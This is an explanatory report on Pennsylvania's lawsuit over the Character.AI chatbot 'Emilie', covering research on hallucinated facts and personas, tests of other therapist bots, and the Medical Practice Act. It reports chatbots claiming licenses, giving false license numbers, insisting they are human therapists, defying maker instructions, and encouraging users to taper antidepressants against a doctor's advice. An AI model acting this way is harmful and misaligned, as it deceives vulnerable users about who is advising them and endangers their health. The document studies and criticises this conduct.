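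In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday as a day and month, but only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong and all in the requested format. A model can learn the format from many examples, but it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so it has to guess unless that birthday appeared often enough in its training text. The researchers calculate that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a newly trained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

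Later training often fails to stop models from making things up. Most of the tests that developers use to compare models give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know," so a model scores higher if it guesses when it is uncertain.

A license number also has a predictable format but unpredictable digits. Pennsylvania publishes many of these numbers, typically with two letters and six digits, so a number in that format is a likely continuation of "my PA license number is." Unlike a guess at Kalai's birthday, no number Emilie gave could have been correct, because Emilie has no license. The letters PS in its number, which seem to belong to psychologists, fit this explanation because they tend to appear near "Pennsylvania," "license" and words beginning with "psych." They may also simply be the start of "psychiatry."

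The other possibility is that Emilie's maker typed the number into the chatbot's settings. That is unlikely, since few makers write a detailed biography. Someone could have tested it by asking for the number again in a new chat. A number from the settings would tend to stay the same, while an invented one would probably change, as the birthdays did, because a model chooses among likely continuations partly at random. The state's lawyers don't mention a second chat.

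### How often a persona produces a false biography

The closest experiment to Emilie's case is *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), by Diep, a Google researcher. Diep tested sixteen openly available models in each of four professional roles (neurosurgeon, financial advisor, small business owner and classical musician) and, for comparison, as a plain "AI assistant" and with no role at all. In each conversation, the model answered four questions about its expertise, beginning with how it had acquired its knowledge. Diep ran fifty conversations for each model in each condition, which produced 19,200 answers, and used another model to judge whether the model had acknowledged being an AI in each answer.

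Models given no professional role acknowledged being an AI in at least 99.8% of answers, compared with 36.2% for models given one. The rate was lowest for the neurosurgeon role, at 24.0% over the whole conversation and 3.8% on the opening question. In one conversation that Diep reproduces, the "neurosurgeon" described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations.

The results can't be applied directly to Emilie. Diep's instructions told the neurosurgeon that it had 25 years of experience at top medical centers, which gave the models a human career to elaborate on, whereas the phrase "Doctor of psychiatry" includes no career history. None of the questions was about a license, and an answer that didn't mention AI didn't necessarily contain a false credential. Diep also didn't test Character.AI's model, which matters because disclosure rates across the professional roles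 ranged from 2.8% to 74.2% among the sixteen models tested. Model size explained very little of that variation, which suggests that how a developer trains a model may matter more.

Diep then tested changes to the neurosurgeon's instructions in another 12,800 answers. A general instruction to prioritize honesty raised the share of answers that acknowledged being an AI only slightly, from 22.7% to 26.2%. Telling the model that it was "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon, which labels the role as fiction, lowered the share to 12.4%. Adding a sentence that told the model to be honest if anyone asked what it really was raised it to 66.6%, so the models could keep the role and still admit what they were.

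### An invented fact, a fictional role or a lie?

People who discuss chatbots like Emilie often confuse invention, role-play and deceit. A model invents a fact when it generates a specific claim that has no source. It plays a fictional role when it generates what a character would say, which can be true in the story but false in the world. For either to be deceit, the speaker must also know the claim is false and make it in order to be believed.

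There is strong evidence that Emilie's license number was invented. The state says the number isn't valid for practicing medicine, and the model had no register to take a real one from. The evidence that Emilie was playing a fictional role is also good, since the character's description gave both Emilie and the visitor a role. But the same "yes" could entertain a user who knows it is fiction and mislead one who doesn't.

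There is much less evidence of an intent to deceive. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models play historical figures and used "probes," small programs trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether it is processing a true or a false statement. A model playing Darwin will readily assert outdated science. With prompting alone, or with additional training on in-character answers, the models' statements changed a great deal but the probe readings hardly did. On a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, the additional training raised the score of the character's mistaken beliefs by 0.05 in the larger model.

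That finding could be evidence that Emilie lied. If something inside the model still registered "I am licensed in Pennsylvania" as false while it produced those words, the model arguably had the knowledge that a lie requires. But an actor playing Darwin has that knowledge too and isn't lying. The researchers also tested beliefs about the world, not a model's claims about itself, and a more intensive kind of character training did shift the signal somewhat.

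Showing intent would require evidence that the replies were aimed at making the user believe them, for example that the model claimed a license more often to users who seemed easy to fool. Nobody has produced such evidence for Emilie. One of the Instagram characters tested for 404 Media's *Instagram's AI Chatbots Lie About Being Licensed Therapists* gave the license number LP94372 and then offered to guide the reporter through verifying it. A human impostor might bluff that way, but it would be an odd way to avoid detection, and real psychologists ordinarily say such things. Diep calls such claims "credential fabrication" and explicitly doesn't attribute an intent to deceive.

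Even if the model has no intentions, Emilie's creator might have wanted to fool visitors, or the company might have known about such claims and done nothing about them. The petition doesn't allege either.

### What a developer could do, and what it would cost fiction

A developer could make characters refuse to claim a license, even in character. The easiest way is to add a sentence to every prompt, but Diep's most effective sentence still left a third of answers without any disclosure. The consumer group CFA set up a test character on Meta's platform and instructed it not to present itself as licensed. It still claimed a North Carolina license and gave a fake number on request, 404 Media reported.

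Meta tried a firmer fix in 2025. In 404 Media's *Senators Demand Meta Answer For AI Chatbots Posing as Licensed Therapists*, a reporter went back to several therapist characters in June and found that they now refused to give license numbers. One said its provisional license had expired, which was also false. The fix missed a character the reporter had made, which still sent a license number. It also disrupted a "Mafia CEO" character that had never claimed to be licensed. When asked if it was a licensed therapist, the character dropped its gangster persona and offered a space to talk through the user's feelings.

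A better version would let a character keep its title and voice and rule out only the claim to hold a real license. Few stories depend on that claim, though one about a con artist might. If developers train models too broadly against deceit, the models may also get worse at playing villains. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had leading models play 800 characters and scored how faithfully they did it. The average was 3.21 for the most virtuous characters and 2.62 for villains, on a scale where a performance with no inconsistencies scores about 5. The models lost the most points on traits such as "deceitful" and "manipulative," which the researchers attribute to safety training.

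Breaking character on health questions would have worked earliest with Emilie, when the investigator described his symptoms and before any credentials came up. Ordinary chatbots already do part of this. Across 35,055 mental health answers from 41 models, *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) found that 85% advised seeing a professional, but only 11% included a disclaimer that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice. Advice to see a professional isn't enough when the chatbot is playing a professional, as Emilie was when it suggested an assessment and then said it could carry it out.

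This safeguard would disrupt fiction the most. Characters fall ill, grieve and despair, and a user who types "I feel empty" may be describing themselves or the widow they are playing. If the program broke character every time, it would ruin a hospital drama. It could instead ask once, out of character, whether the user is talking about their own health. That would only interrupt the scene, but some users would answer falsely to keep playing.

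A company can also screen characters before users can chat with them. Meta automatically checks each character a user creates, rejects those that fail and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers, according to Nie and colleagues. Wei and colleagues built a program that identifies a platform's less safe characters from features such as occupation and personality. It scored 0.81 out of 1 on a measure that combines how many of these characters it catches with how often it is right. They weren't looking for false credentials in particular, but "Doctor of psychiatry" would be easy to find. So would the Character.AI characters that Lee and Joseph found openly claiming to act as therapists and inviting users to discuss self-harm.

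If a platform rejected all of these, it would also lose every fictional psychiatrist, including ones nobody could mistake for a real doctor. Paying human reviewers could save some of them. Screening also misses characters that take on the role of a doctor later. When White tested a Replika character, it first said it couldn't give medical advice, then gave a false license number after White told it that it was a doctor.

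Blocking license-like numbers is the narrowest of these measures. Software could scan each reply before the user sees it and remove any string of letters and digits that follows words like "license number." This would remove little from fiction, perhaps a detective's badge number or a private pilot's certificate number. But Emilie would still have said yes when asked about Pennsylvania. Used alone, the filter could leave a patient worse off, because the number was the one part of Emilie's story that was easy to look up.

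## Was Emilie an isolated case?

Emilie was not unusual in claiming a license. By June 2026, reporters and consumer groups had gotten false claims of professional credentials from other Character.AI characters, Instagram chatbots and characters on five more services. It is much harder to say how often such characters do this, because nearly all the evidence comes from people who were looking for the behavior and asked the question most likely to produce it.

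### Spotlight PA's test

A month after the state sued, Spotlight PA tested other services with a method similar to the investigator's. In *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose*, White describes choosing ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots from online articles and message boards. White picked an existing doctor character on some services and generated one from a typed description on others, then gave the chatbots hypothetical lists of symptoms and asked for a diagnosis.

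Characters on five services (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false Pennsylvania medical license number when White asked for one. Some of the chatbots had at first said they needed more information before making a diagnosis, as a careful doctor might.

The closest match to Emilie was "Dr. Jenna," a ready-made character on Talkie. It told White that the symptoms could come from "suffering from depression" and asked about family history. When asked for its credentials, it claimed five years of practice and gave the license number "12345." Most people would probably doubt that number, whereas Emilie's looked like a Pennsylvania license number. Talkie listed more than 37,000 "connectors" for Dr. Jenna. If those are people who have chatted with it, Dr. Jenna may have reached far more users than Emilie, whose 45,500 interactions are probably messages.

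Replika and Nomi users have to create their own characters. The Replika character first declined to give advice, and it supplied a number only after White told it that it was a doctor. A user who has just told a program to be a doctor has good reason to know that it isn't one, so the Replika result is good evidence that a model will back up the role it is given, but weaker evidence that anyone would be fooled.

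ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed medical professionals under the same circumstances. All three are general assistants, so the difference may lie in how companies set up role-playing products. But general-purpose models can behave similarly. In Diep's experiment, openly available models often stopped acknowledging that they were AI once they had a professional role.

White's test was small, with one reporter and ten services. White names only the five services whose characters gave false license numbers, so it is unclear whether characters on the others refused, or claimed a license without giving a number. Asking for a license number is also a leading question. White chose the services for their popularity, but even in a random sample, five out of ten would fit a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%, by the usual 95% standard. The result is also a share of services,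 so it is weak evidence of how many doctor characters on any one service would give a false number.

Replika told White that it had "taken measures" to address "valid concerns" raised in the Pennsylvania suit, but didn't say what they were. Kindroid defended the invented number as part of the role. The other three companies didn't answer questions about their safeguards.

### When the number belongs to a real doctor

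The Pennsylvania television station WNEP seems to have gotten a more troubling result in early May. Its headline, which the Shapiro Administration included in a list of press coverage of the suit, was "The bot gave us the medical license number of an actual doctor." The headline is thin evidence for such a serious claim, since it doesn't identify the doctor or the character, or indicate whether the chatbot also gave the doctor's name.

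Emilie wasn't the first chatbot to claim to be licensed. In May 2025, The San Francisco Standard reported that bots from at least two companies had used real therapists' license numbers, according to a line quoted by the news aggregator PulseAugur in *AI Bots Impersonate Therapists, Steal License Numbers*.

A model could produce a real license number without access to a register. It could guess one by chance. If a state had issued 400,000 of the million possible six-digit numbers, a random six-digit guess would match a real license two times in five. The model could also reproduce a number that appeared often enough in its training text.

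A real license number is worse for a patient than an invalid one because looking it up in the state's register of doctors brings up a license, possibly a current one in good standing. A search for "12345" or Emilie's number should have found no match. With a real number, the only warning would be the name on the record, and a patient who knows the character only by a first name has little to compare it with.

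If a chatbot gives a real license number, the doctor who holds that license could also be harmed. They could face questions, or a complaint to the board, about advice they never gave, and they would have no way to know about the conversation beforehand.

Emilie's own number would raise this problem if it belonged to someone in another profession, which the state's lawyers didn't rule out.

### Warnings from psychologists

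Therapist characters on Character.AI had raised concern at least a year and a half before Pennsylvania sued. In the fall of 2024, after a Florida mother sued the company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, the news site Futurism found dozens of characters that advertised expertise in subjects such as "suicide prevention" and "crisis intervention." Nothing indicated that an expert had helped make them.

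A second lawsuit, filed in Texas that December, argued that the platform's therapist characters broke laws against practicing a mental health profession without a license. Pennsylvania's suit makes a similar argument about medicine. Prompted by the first two lawsuits, the American Psychological Association (APA), the largest professional organization for US psychologists, wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, also in December. The APA's chief executive, Arthur Evans, asked the FTC to investigate chatbots that misrepresented themselves as human and as "qualified, licensed professionals," as Dupré reported in *American Psychological Association Urges FTC to Investigate AI Chatbots*.

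Evans repeated the warning to an FTC panel in February 2025, citing the court cases of two teenagers who had consulted "psychologists" on Character.AI. He argued, according to The Star's *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025), that these chatbots reinforce a user's thinking when a therapist would challenge it, and could lead vulnerable people to harm themselves or others. The APA was drawing on lawsuits and professional judgment and hadn't surveyed the characters.

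Dupré tried a popular "therapist" on Character.AI, with more than a million logged chats, that claimed to be licensed and to have a Harvard degree. When Dupré asked whether it was an AI running on the company's service, it replied, "I am a real-life trained therapist." As far as the petition shows, Emilie never said it was a real person, because the investigator didn't ask.

### The consumer groups' complaint

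On June 12, 2025, the Consumer Federation of America and 21 other organizations asked the FTC, and the attorneys general and mental health licensing boards of every state, to investigate Character.AI and Meta. Their complaint, *In re Unlicensed Practice of Medicine and Mental Health Provider Impersonation* (2025), has the best evidence about Character.AI, Emilie's platform.

A search for "licensed therapist" on Character.AI brought up a character called "Therapist," with the tagline "I'm a licensed CBT therapist" (CBT is cognitive behavioral therapy). It had 46 million interactions, about a thousand times as many as Emilie. The groups also listed two characters described as licensed trauma therapists, one with over 800,000 interactions and one with over 33,000, and counted around sixty more therapy-related characters.

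When a tester asked the character "Therapist" whether it was licensed, it claimed two counseling credentials but refused to give a license number, saying its code of ethics didn't allow it. A survey that counted only false license numbers would score that answer as safe, even though the character still claimed to be licensed and invented a reason not to prove it.

The testers also made the trauma therapist that claimed a North Carolina license. One of them had asked for its license numbers and added that they were "glad to see you are a licensed therapist." That message was very leading, but the character went along with it even though its settings specified that it was unlicensed. The testers couldn't find the number it gave, 5255, in the register of the state board for social workers.

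The complaint describes this character among its Character.AI tests and refers to screenshots of Character.AI's setup pages, so 404 Media's *AI Therapy Bots Are Conducting 'Illegal Behavior,' Digital Rights Organizations Say* probably confused the two platforms when it said the character was on Meta's. That makes the result more relevant to Pennsylvania's case, because a character on the same platform had claimed a license against its maker's instructions nearly a year before the state sued. A character can therefore make false claims even if its maker writes nothing false.

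The testers found similar behavior on Meta's platform, where a chatbot claimed licenses in Washington, New York and Maryland, then in 33 other jurisdictions. Its "secure link" for verifying them led to a page that didn't exist. 404 Media had already tested therapist chatbots there for weeks that spring and found that most invented credentials when pressed. The reporter, Samantha Cole, later told the podcast network TWiT that "probably 99%" of those she tried had claimed to be real therapists. That is the highest figure anyone has offered, but she was estimating from memory and had made some of the chatbots herself.

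### What the authorities did

The complaint and the press reports got attention quickly, though Meta received more of it at first. Four US senators wrote to Meta in June and said their staff had reproduced many of the journalists' results.

On August 18, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation of Meta and Character.AI under the state's consumer protection laws. The Office of the Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Investigates Meta and Character.AI* (2025) says that chatbots had impersonated licensed professionals, fabricated qualifications and promised privacy while the companies logged the conversations. Paxton sent the companies civil investigative demands, which require them to hand over information. JURIST's *Texas launches inquiry into deceptive advertising and privacy risks in AI therapy* (2025) reports that the inquiry was partly about whether the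 chatbots had led children to believe they were getting real mental health care.

Paxton's announcement doesn't describe any tests by his office, and its main points match the complaint that the consumer groups had addressed to every state attorney general two months earlier. The announcement is therefore better evidence that officials took the complaint seriously than that anyone had confirmed its claims.

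In September the FTC announced an inquiry into several companies that make chatbots and characters, including Meta and Character.AI. The same month, the APA's chief of psychology presented the association's concerns to a Senate subcommittee in his testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (Prinstein, 2025).

By October, Illinois and Nevada had banned the use of AI to treat mental health, and Utah required therapy chatbots to disclose clearly that they weren't human, according to Fortune (2025). But many of the new laws don't cover general chatbots that aren't marketed as therapy. A platform marketed as entertainment might not be covered either, even if thousands of its users are talking to a "therapist."

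In December, 42 attorneys general wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, asking for stronger safeguards against chatbots that flatter users or encourage delusions. Kentucky's suit followed a month later, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes it as the first chatbot harm case by a state.

The therapist characters were still on Character.AI that January. Hengesbach and Winters (2026) held open-ended conversations with five of the platform's most-used "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters for *No license required*, a report for CFA and the consumer group U.S. PIRG Education Fund. At first the characters discouraged harmful steps such as abruptly stopping medication. As the conversations went on, two of them supported the test user in tapering off antidepressants under the characters' supervision and wrote personalized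 tapering plans. One encouraged the user to follow its advice over the doctor's.

Those conversations went much further than anything in the petition, where Emilie only offers an assessment. They also suggest that a short chat may be a poor guide to what a character will do later, and the investigator's chat seems to have been short, at least as the state's lawyers describe it. Hengesbach and Winters tested only five characters and chose them for their popularity, so two in five isn't an estimate of the rate across the platform.

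### Do users believe it?

In all of these tests, the person typing knew the therapist or doctor was a program, so the results are evidence of what characters write but not of how many ordinary users would believe it.

Character.AI has maintained that its notices prevent confusion. In its response to the APA's letter, the company pointed to a line at the foot of each chat saying that the character is not a real person and that users should treat what it says as fiction. For characters with names that included words such as "psychologist," "therapist" or "doctor," it had also added a stronger warning against relying on them for professional advice. Emilie's name includes none of these words, so the stronger warning may not have appeared in its chat if the company was still going by names in 2026 and didn't count the description "Doctor of psychiatry."

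In 2025, the consumer groups saw a warning of this kind on the "Therapist" character. The notice that the character wasn't a real person or a licensed professional was in smaller text than the tagline claiming a license, and was visible only during the first messages. The platform's emails inviting the tester back, with the subject line "Therapy bot sent you a message," didn't include the warning. The tester received emails promoting ten different therapist characters in the two and a half weeks after they stopped chatting.

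Jennifer Kraschnewski, a physician at Penn State, told White she wasn't convinced that disclaimers get through to users, many of whom bring their symptoms to a chatbot as they would to a search engine. This is a doctor's impression, but it is plausible, partly because a character can contradict the disclaimer, as Dupré's did when it insisted it was human. A user who sincerely asks "Are you licensed?" is probably already unsure, and the character's answer is more recent, more personal and more prominent than the disclaimer.

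On the other hand, many users surely know that the characters are fictional. Someone who chats with both a pirate and a psychiatrist probably doesn't think either is real. The 46 million interactions with "Therapist" could have come from a great many such users, along with some who were seriously ill and believed everything it said, but the total doesn't show how many there were of each.

Researchers could test this directly by showing people conversations like Emilie's, varying whether the chatbot claims a license and where the notice appears, and then asking who they thought was replying. They would also need to follow people over time, since trust may build over weeks of chatting. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, wrote in August that much of what is known about people's interactions with AI chatbots comes from short-term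 studies or the companies' own disclosures. She suggested that Congress could fund long-term studies.

No one has measured the share of characters that claim a license either, although that would be easier to do. A researcher could take a random sample of a platform's doctor and therapist characters, ask each one the same neutral question in several fresh chats, and weight the answers by how much people use each character. Character Technologies could get a better measurement by searching its own logs for license claims, including those made to users who never asked.

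## Does what Emilie said count as practicing medicine without a license?

It probably would if a human had said it. An unlicensed person who tells a Pennsylvanian that they are a state-licensed psychiatrist breaks the Medical Practice Act, even if they never treat anyone. But Emilie is a chatbot, and the state is suing Character Technologies, the company that runs it. It is harder to say whether the company broke the law when its chatbot made that claim.

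### The state's single claim

The suit has one count, a violation of the Medical Practice Act. Early in the petition, lawyers for the Pennsylvania Department of State write that the company practices medicine "by allowing" a character that holds itself out as a licensed doctor to talk with the public. Later they write that the company did so "through the use of" its artificial intelligence system. The first wording would mean that the company failed to stop someone else from acting, while the second would mean that it acted itself.

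The lawyers then argue that Emilie acted unlawfully by using the title "Psychiatrist" and by giving a false license number to show that it was licensed. They mention depression and the assessment only in their account of the conversation, not in their legal argument.

Pennsylvania relied on a 1985 statute because it had no law on AI in health care, according to Troutman's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026). The law firm thinks any state with a broadly worded ban on unlicensed medicine could do the same.

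The statute's age is unlikely to be a problem. In 2022 the Commonwealth Court, where the state filed this suit, upheld an order against a chiropractor who treated only animals, although no Pennsylvania statute mentions animal chiropractic. Leadbetter (2022) reasoned in *Maria McElwee v. Bureau of Professional and Occupational Affairs* that the existing definition of veterinary medicine was broad enough to cover it. The opinion cites earlier rulings that eyebrow threading counts as hair removal and hair braiding as arranging hair, so both require a cosmetology license. Character Technologies would probably fail if it argued only that the Medical Practice Act doesn't mention chatbots, although human beings did the work in all of those cases.

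### What the Act forbids

The main ban is in section 422.10, reproduced in FindLaw's *Unauthorized practice of medicine and surgery*. Nobody except a medical doctor may:

1. practice medicine and surgery,
2. purport to practice it,
3. hold forth as authorized to practice it by using a title, or
4. otherwise hold forth as authorized to practice it.

Someone can "hold forth" as authorized to practice medicine without examining, advising or charging anybody. The listed titles include "physician" and "doctor of a designated disease." Psychiatry is a specialty, not a disease, but the list is expressly open-ended, so it almost certainly covers "Doctor of psychiatry."

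Pennsylvania has long treated falsely claiming to be a doctor as a separate offense. Appeals judge Linn described the prosecution of a chiropractor who worked from 1919 to 1922 without a state certificate. Under an earlier medical law, he was convicted on separate counts of practicing medicine, presenting himself as a practitioner, and diagnosing disease.

Under section 422.38 of the Pennsylvania Statutes, *Injunctions against unlawful practice* (1985), no one may "practice, or attempt to offer to practice" medicine without a valid license, and the State Board of Medicine can ask a court for an injunction against violators. The Board doesn't have to show that anyone was injured. If the court finds unlawful practice, it "shall enjoin" the offender until he has a license, so a judge can't excuse a violation as trivial.

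Section 422.10 bans holding forth, but section 422.38, which the state accuses the company of violating, refers only to practicing and attempting to offer to practice. The state's lawyers connect the two sections by treating all four items in section 422.10 as the Act's definition of unauthorized practice. That reading is reasonable because the section's heading is "Unauthorized practice of medicine and surgery" and the Act has no other definition of "practice."

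The company could reply that practicing is only one item on the list, and that legislators wrote a broader definition when they wanted one. The veterinary law that Leadbetter applied defines practice to include representing oneself as a practitioner, and it covers advice given "by any means, including the electronic transmission of data." Similar wording in the medical law would make the state's argument easier.

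If a court agreed with the company on this point, the state could still argue that Emilie had attempted to offer medical services. The state would then have to rely on the conversation about the assessment more than its lawyers seem to have planned.

### Which of Emilie's statements matter most

| What the investigator read | Closest forbidden conduct | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." | Holding forth by a title | Well, but the character's maker probably wrote it |
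| A mention of depression and a question about booking an assessment | Practicing | Poorly |
| Emilie could do the assessment "as a Doctor" | Purporting to practice | Fairly well |
| A London medical degree, seven years of practice and British registration | Purporting to practice | Partly, since none of it would authorize practice in Pennsylvania |
| "I actually am licensed in PA" | Otherwise holding forth | Very well |
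| License number PS306189 | Otherwise holding forth | Very well, as support for the claim above it |

Pennsylvania's case depends mostly on Emilie's claim to be licensed. Emilie also had a doctor's title, mentioned depression and said it could do an assessment, but the same is true of many fictional doctors. Even without the assessment, Pennsylvania could still show that Emilie falsely claimed to hold a real license from a particular state and gave a license number.

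One small weakness in the claim is that Emilie never specified a *medical* license in the lines the state quotes, and the license number it gave looks like a psychologist's. The company could argue that Emilie claimed a different kind of license, but that reading is strained because Emilie had presented itself as a doctor specializing in psychiatry.

### Was the assessment medicine?

The state doesn't have to prove that someone gave or prescribed drugs to show that they practiced medicine. Under the Act's definitions, which FindLaw reproduces, medicine includes the healing art "with or without drugs," and the healing arts cover diagnosis and treatment of any ailment "in any manner whatsoever." The Commonwealth Court has read this broad wording more narrowly than the Board would like.

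Diane Goslin was a lay midwife who gave prenatal checkups, helped with home births and did Pap tests. The Board ordered her to stop and fined her $10,000 for practicing medicine without a license, plus $1,000 for practicing midwifery without one. The court reversed the order in *D. Goslin v. State Board of Medicine* (Friedman, 2008). On the medical charge, it held that the Board had shown only that she practiced midwifery, which couldn't count as practicing medicine because the Act lets licensed nurse-midwives do it without being doctors.

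The same reasoning could help Character Technologies. Psychologists aren't medical doctors either, and they lawfully assess people for depression, so offering such an assessment isn't necessarily offering to practice medicine. The state could answer that the investigator asked about an assessment to see if medication could help, which is closer to a physician's work.

Emilie's mention of depression is even weaker evidence. In the animal chiropractic case, Leadbetter relied on a dictionary definition of diagnosis as determining a condition by examining the patient or studying the symptoms. Emilie seems to have raised depression as something to assess, so it hadn't determined a condition yet.

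Two of the seven judges in *Goslin v. State Board of Medicine* would have read the Act more broadly. In dissent, Judge Smith-Ribner argued that Goslin was practicing medicine when she judged which pregnancies were normal and whether an emergency existed. Smith-Ribner thought the court should defer to the Board's expertise, and that the Board had to protect patients even if they had chosen an unlicensed helper and paid nothing. On that view, a program that matches symptoms to possible illnesses might be practicing medicine, and it wouldn't matter that the investigator's account was free.

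Goslin's case is less of a threat to the state than it seems. She told people that she wasn't a certified nurse-midwife licensed by the state, and the Board found that she hadn't held herself out as authorized to practice medicine. Emilie did far less that resembles medicine, but it claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist. The ruling weakens the argument that Emilie's actions were medical, which the state's lawyers barely rely on, but doesn't affect the argument about its claim to have a license.

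### Are a character's words the company's?

National Law Review's *When an AI Chatbot Calls Itself a Doctor* (2026) describes the broader issue as whether a character's role-play can become conduct regulated as medicine. Even if Emilie's words did, the state must show that the company itself engaged in that conduct.

The Act applies to any "person." Under the general definitions for Pennsylvania statutes, reproduced by Counsel Stack, that word includes a corporation unless the context clearly indicates otherwise, while "individual" means a human being. The Shapiro Administration's announcement paraphrased "person" as "individual or entity," which is probably right.

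The company's best reply is that the context shows the word "person" in the ban does not include corporations. Under the Act, only an individual can be a medical doctor, and a court must stop an offender "unless and until he has been duly licensed," which a corporation can never be. This argument seems weak because the legislature wrote "individual" when it defined a doctor but "person" when it wrote the ban. It would also be strange to let a corporation pose as a doctor when an individual may not.

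It is much less clear that the company "held forth." Emilie's claim was about Emilie, and Character Technologies has never told anyone that it is a psychiatrist itself. Section 422.10 doesn't forbid allowing someone else to hold forth, so the petition's words "by allowing" may describe something the section doesn't prohibit. If a user had typed the false license number into a public profile, most people would say that the user made the claim and the website displayed it.

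The state can answer that there is nobody but Character Technologies to blame for most of what Emilie wrote. Emilie isn't a legal person and can't violate a statute. The company's system generated the replies and sent them to the investigator without human involvement. If a clinic's recorded phone message falsely promised callers a licensed doctor, people would blame the clinic. The comparison isn't exact, because someone at the clinic would have chosen the message's words, while nobody at Character Technologies chose Emilie's.

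The Act's wording helps the state a little here. The state's lawyers use the phrase "holding oneself out," which fits a company describing itself. The Act's phrase is "hold forth as authorized," without "oneself," so a court could read it to cover a company that presents its product as authorized.

The answer may also differ between statements. The user who created Emilie probably wrote "Doctor of psychiatry," so the company can plausibly say that someone else made that claim. The model probably generated the claim to a Pennsylvania license and the license number. The license claim is therefore the state's best evidence on this question too, and "through the use of" describes it better than "by allowing."

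The Pennsylvania decisions don't settle the matter. Goslin and both chiropractors treated their patients themselves. A licensing dispute can involve a company, since the named party in the eyebrow threading case that Leadbetter cites was a business, Justringz-Century III Mall. But people do threading by hand, and Pennsylvania licenses salons as well as the people who work in them. A court could accept that a company is responsible for its staff and still hesitate to hold it responsible for a program whose replies no one at the company has read.

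### Does the company have to know?

Neither section mentions knowledge or intent. On the simplest reading, an unlicensed person who holds forth as a doctor breaks the law, whatever they knew or intended. That reading fits a statute meant to protect patients, who are equally misled whether or not the person meant to deceive them. It also fits the remedy, since an injunction stops conduct without punishing anyone.

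On the other reading, the verbs imply a state of mind. People usually "purport" or "hold forth" on purpose, and an "attempt" normally means trying to do something. The same conduct can also lead to criminal prosecution, so judges might be reluctant to read the words so broadly that a company could break the law without knowing it.

The state's lawyers don't allege that Character Technologies knew about Emilie. They could probably show that it knew about the general problem, because the American Psychological Association and consumer groups had complained publicly about its therapist characters long before. A court may not need to decide how much the company knew in April, because an injunction governs future conduct and the company has known about Emilie's alleged statements since the state served the petition.

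### What the state wants the court to do

In its petition, the state requests a cease-and-desist order against the company and doesn't ask for money. An Associated Press report carried by Fortune (2026) described the request as an order to stop the company's *chatbots* from practicing medicine. That wording is natural, but it leaves unclear who is practicing.

The request doesn't specify what the company would have to change. The company could delete Emilie, remove every character with a doctor's title, or keep the characters and stop them from claiming licenses. A court would probably want something more specific than an order to obey the Act, because under such an order the company could be in contempt for one sentence in one of millions of conversations. Since a corporation can't get a medical license, the order would have no natural end date.

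The Shapiro Administration announced that it was seeking a preliminary injunction, and Dechert and Troutman repeated this in their notes on the case, but no one seems to have reported a separate application for one. The court's docket would show whether the state applied later.

The rule that a court "shall enjoin" applies only after the court has found unlawful practice. To get a preliminary injunction before then, the state would have to meet the usual tests, such as showing that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause harm the court couldn't repair later. Emilie's single conversation with an investigator would be weak evidence of urgent harm, although Pennsylvania courts have sometimes treated the violation of a statute as sufficient harm.

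The state also isn't seeking a civil penalty, which the Board can impose itself, as it did on Goslin. The state's lawyers haven't explained why. One possible reason is that the penalty provision covers a person who "practices" medicine. Friedman observed in a footnote that the provision doesn't authorize a penalty for merely holding oneself out as a nurse-midwife. If the same is true for doctors, a penalty case over Emilie would have depended on the assessment.

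### The same conversation under laws written for chatbots

Several states have passed laws aimed at chatbots. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada, but not Pennsylvania. A similar law would solve some of Pennsylvania's problems with Emilie and create others.

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, is the closest match. It lets the state's health licensing boards enforce existing bans on misleading professional titles against anyone who develops or deploys an AI system that uses them. It also prohibits wording that implies that a licensed human is providing the system's advice or assessments. California wouldn't have to argue about who held itself out as a psychiatrist, because the law explicitly covers developers and deployers. Emilie's title and license claim would both be strong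 evidence. Character Technologies might still argue that nobody on a chatbot website thinks a human is replying, which would matter more under this law than under Pennsylvania's. The company is headquartered in California, so it already has to deal with AB 489.

A private suit against OpenAI is also testing California law, but over a chatbot's advice. It alleges that ChatGPT broke the law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*.

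Illinois's HB 1806, which became law in August 2025, bars individuals, corporations and other entities from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Under the law, therapy includes services to diagnose or treat a mental health condition. The state could win under this law without proving that Emilie had claimed a license, and the company couldn't argue that the law covers only humans. But the state would have to show that a character on an entertainment site was offering a therapy service, and one question about booking an assessment might not be enough.

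As first written, New York's bill S7263 would make a chatbot's "proprietor" liable for a substantive response that would be unlicensed practice if a human gave it, according to Yolin (2026), in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*. A proprietor is whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses the underlying model to someone else. Character Technologies would therefore be liable even if another company had built the model behind Emilie.

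Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues that the bill reaches far beyond impersonation and leaves courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. It accepts, however, that a chatbot that claims to be a lawyer, invents a bar number and gives harmful advice is a real consumer protection problem. Emilie did the medical equivalent of the first two, claiming to be a psychiatrist and inventing a license number.

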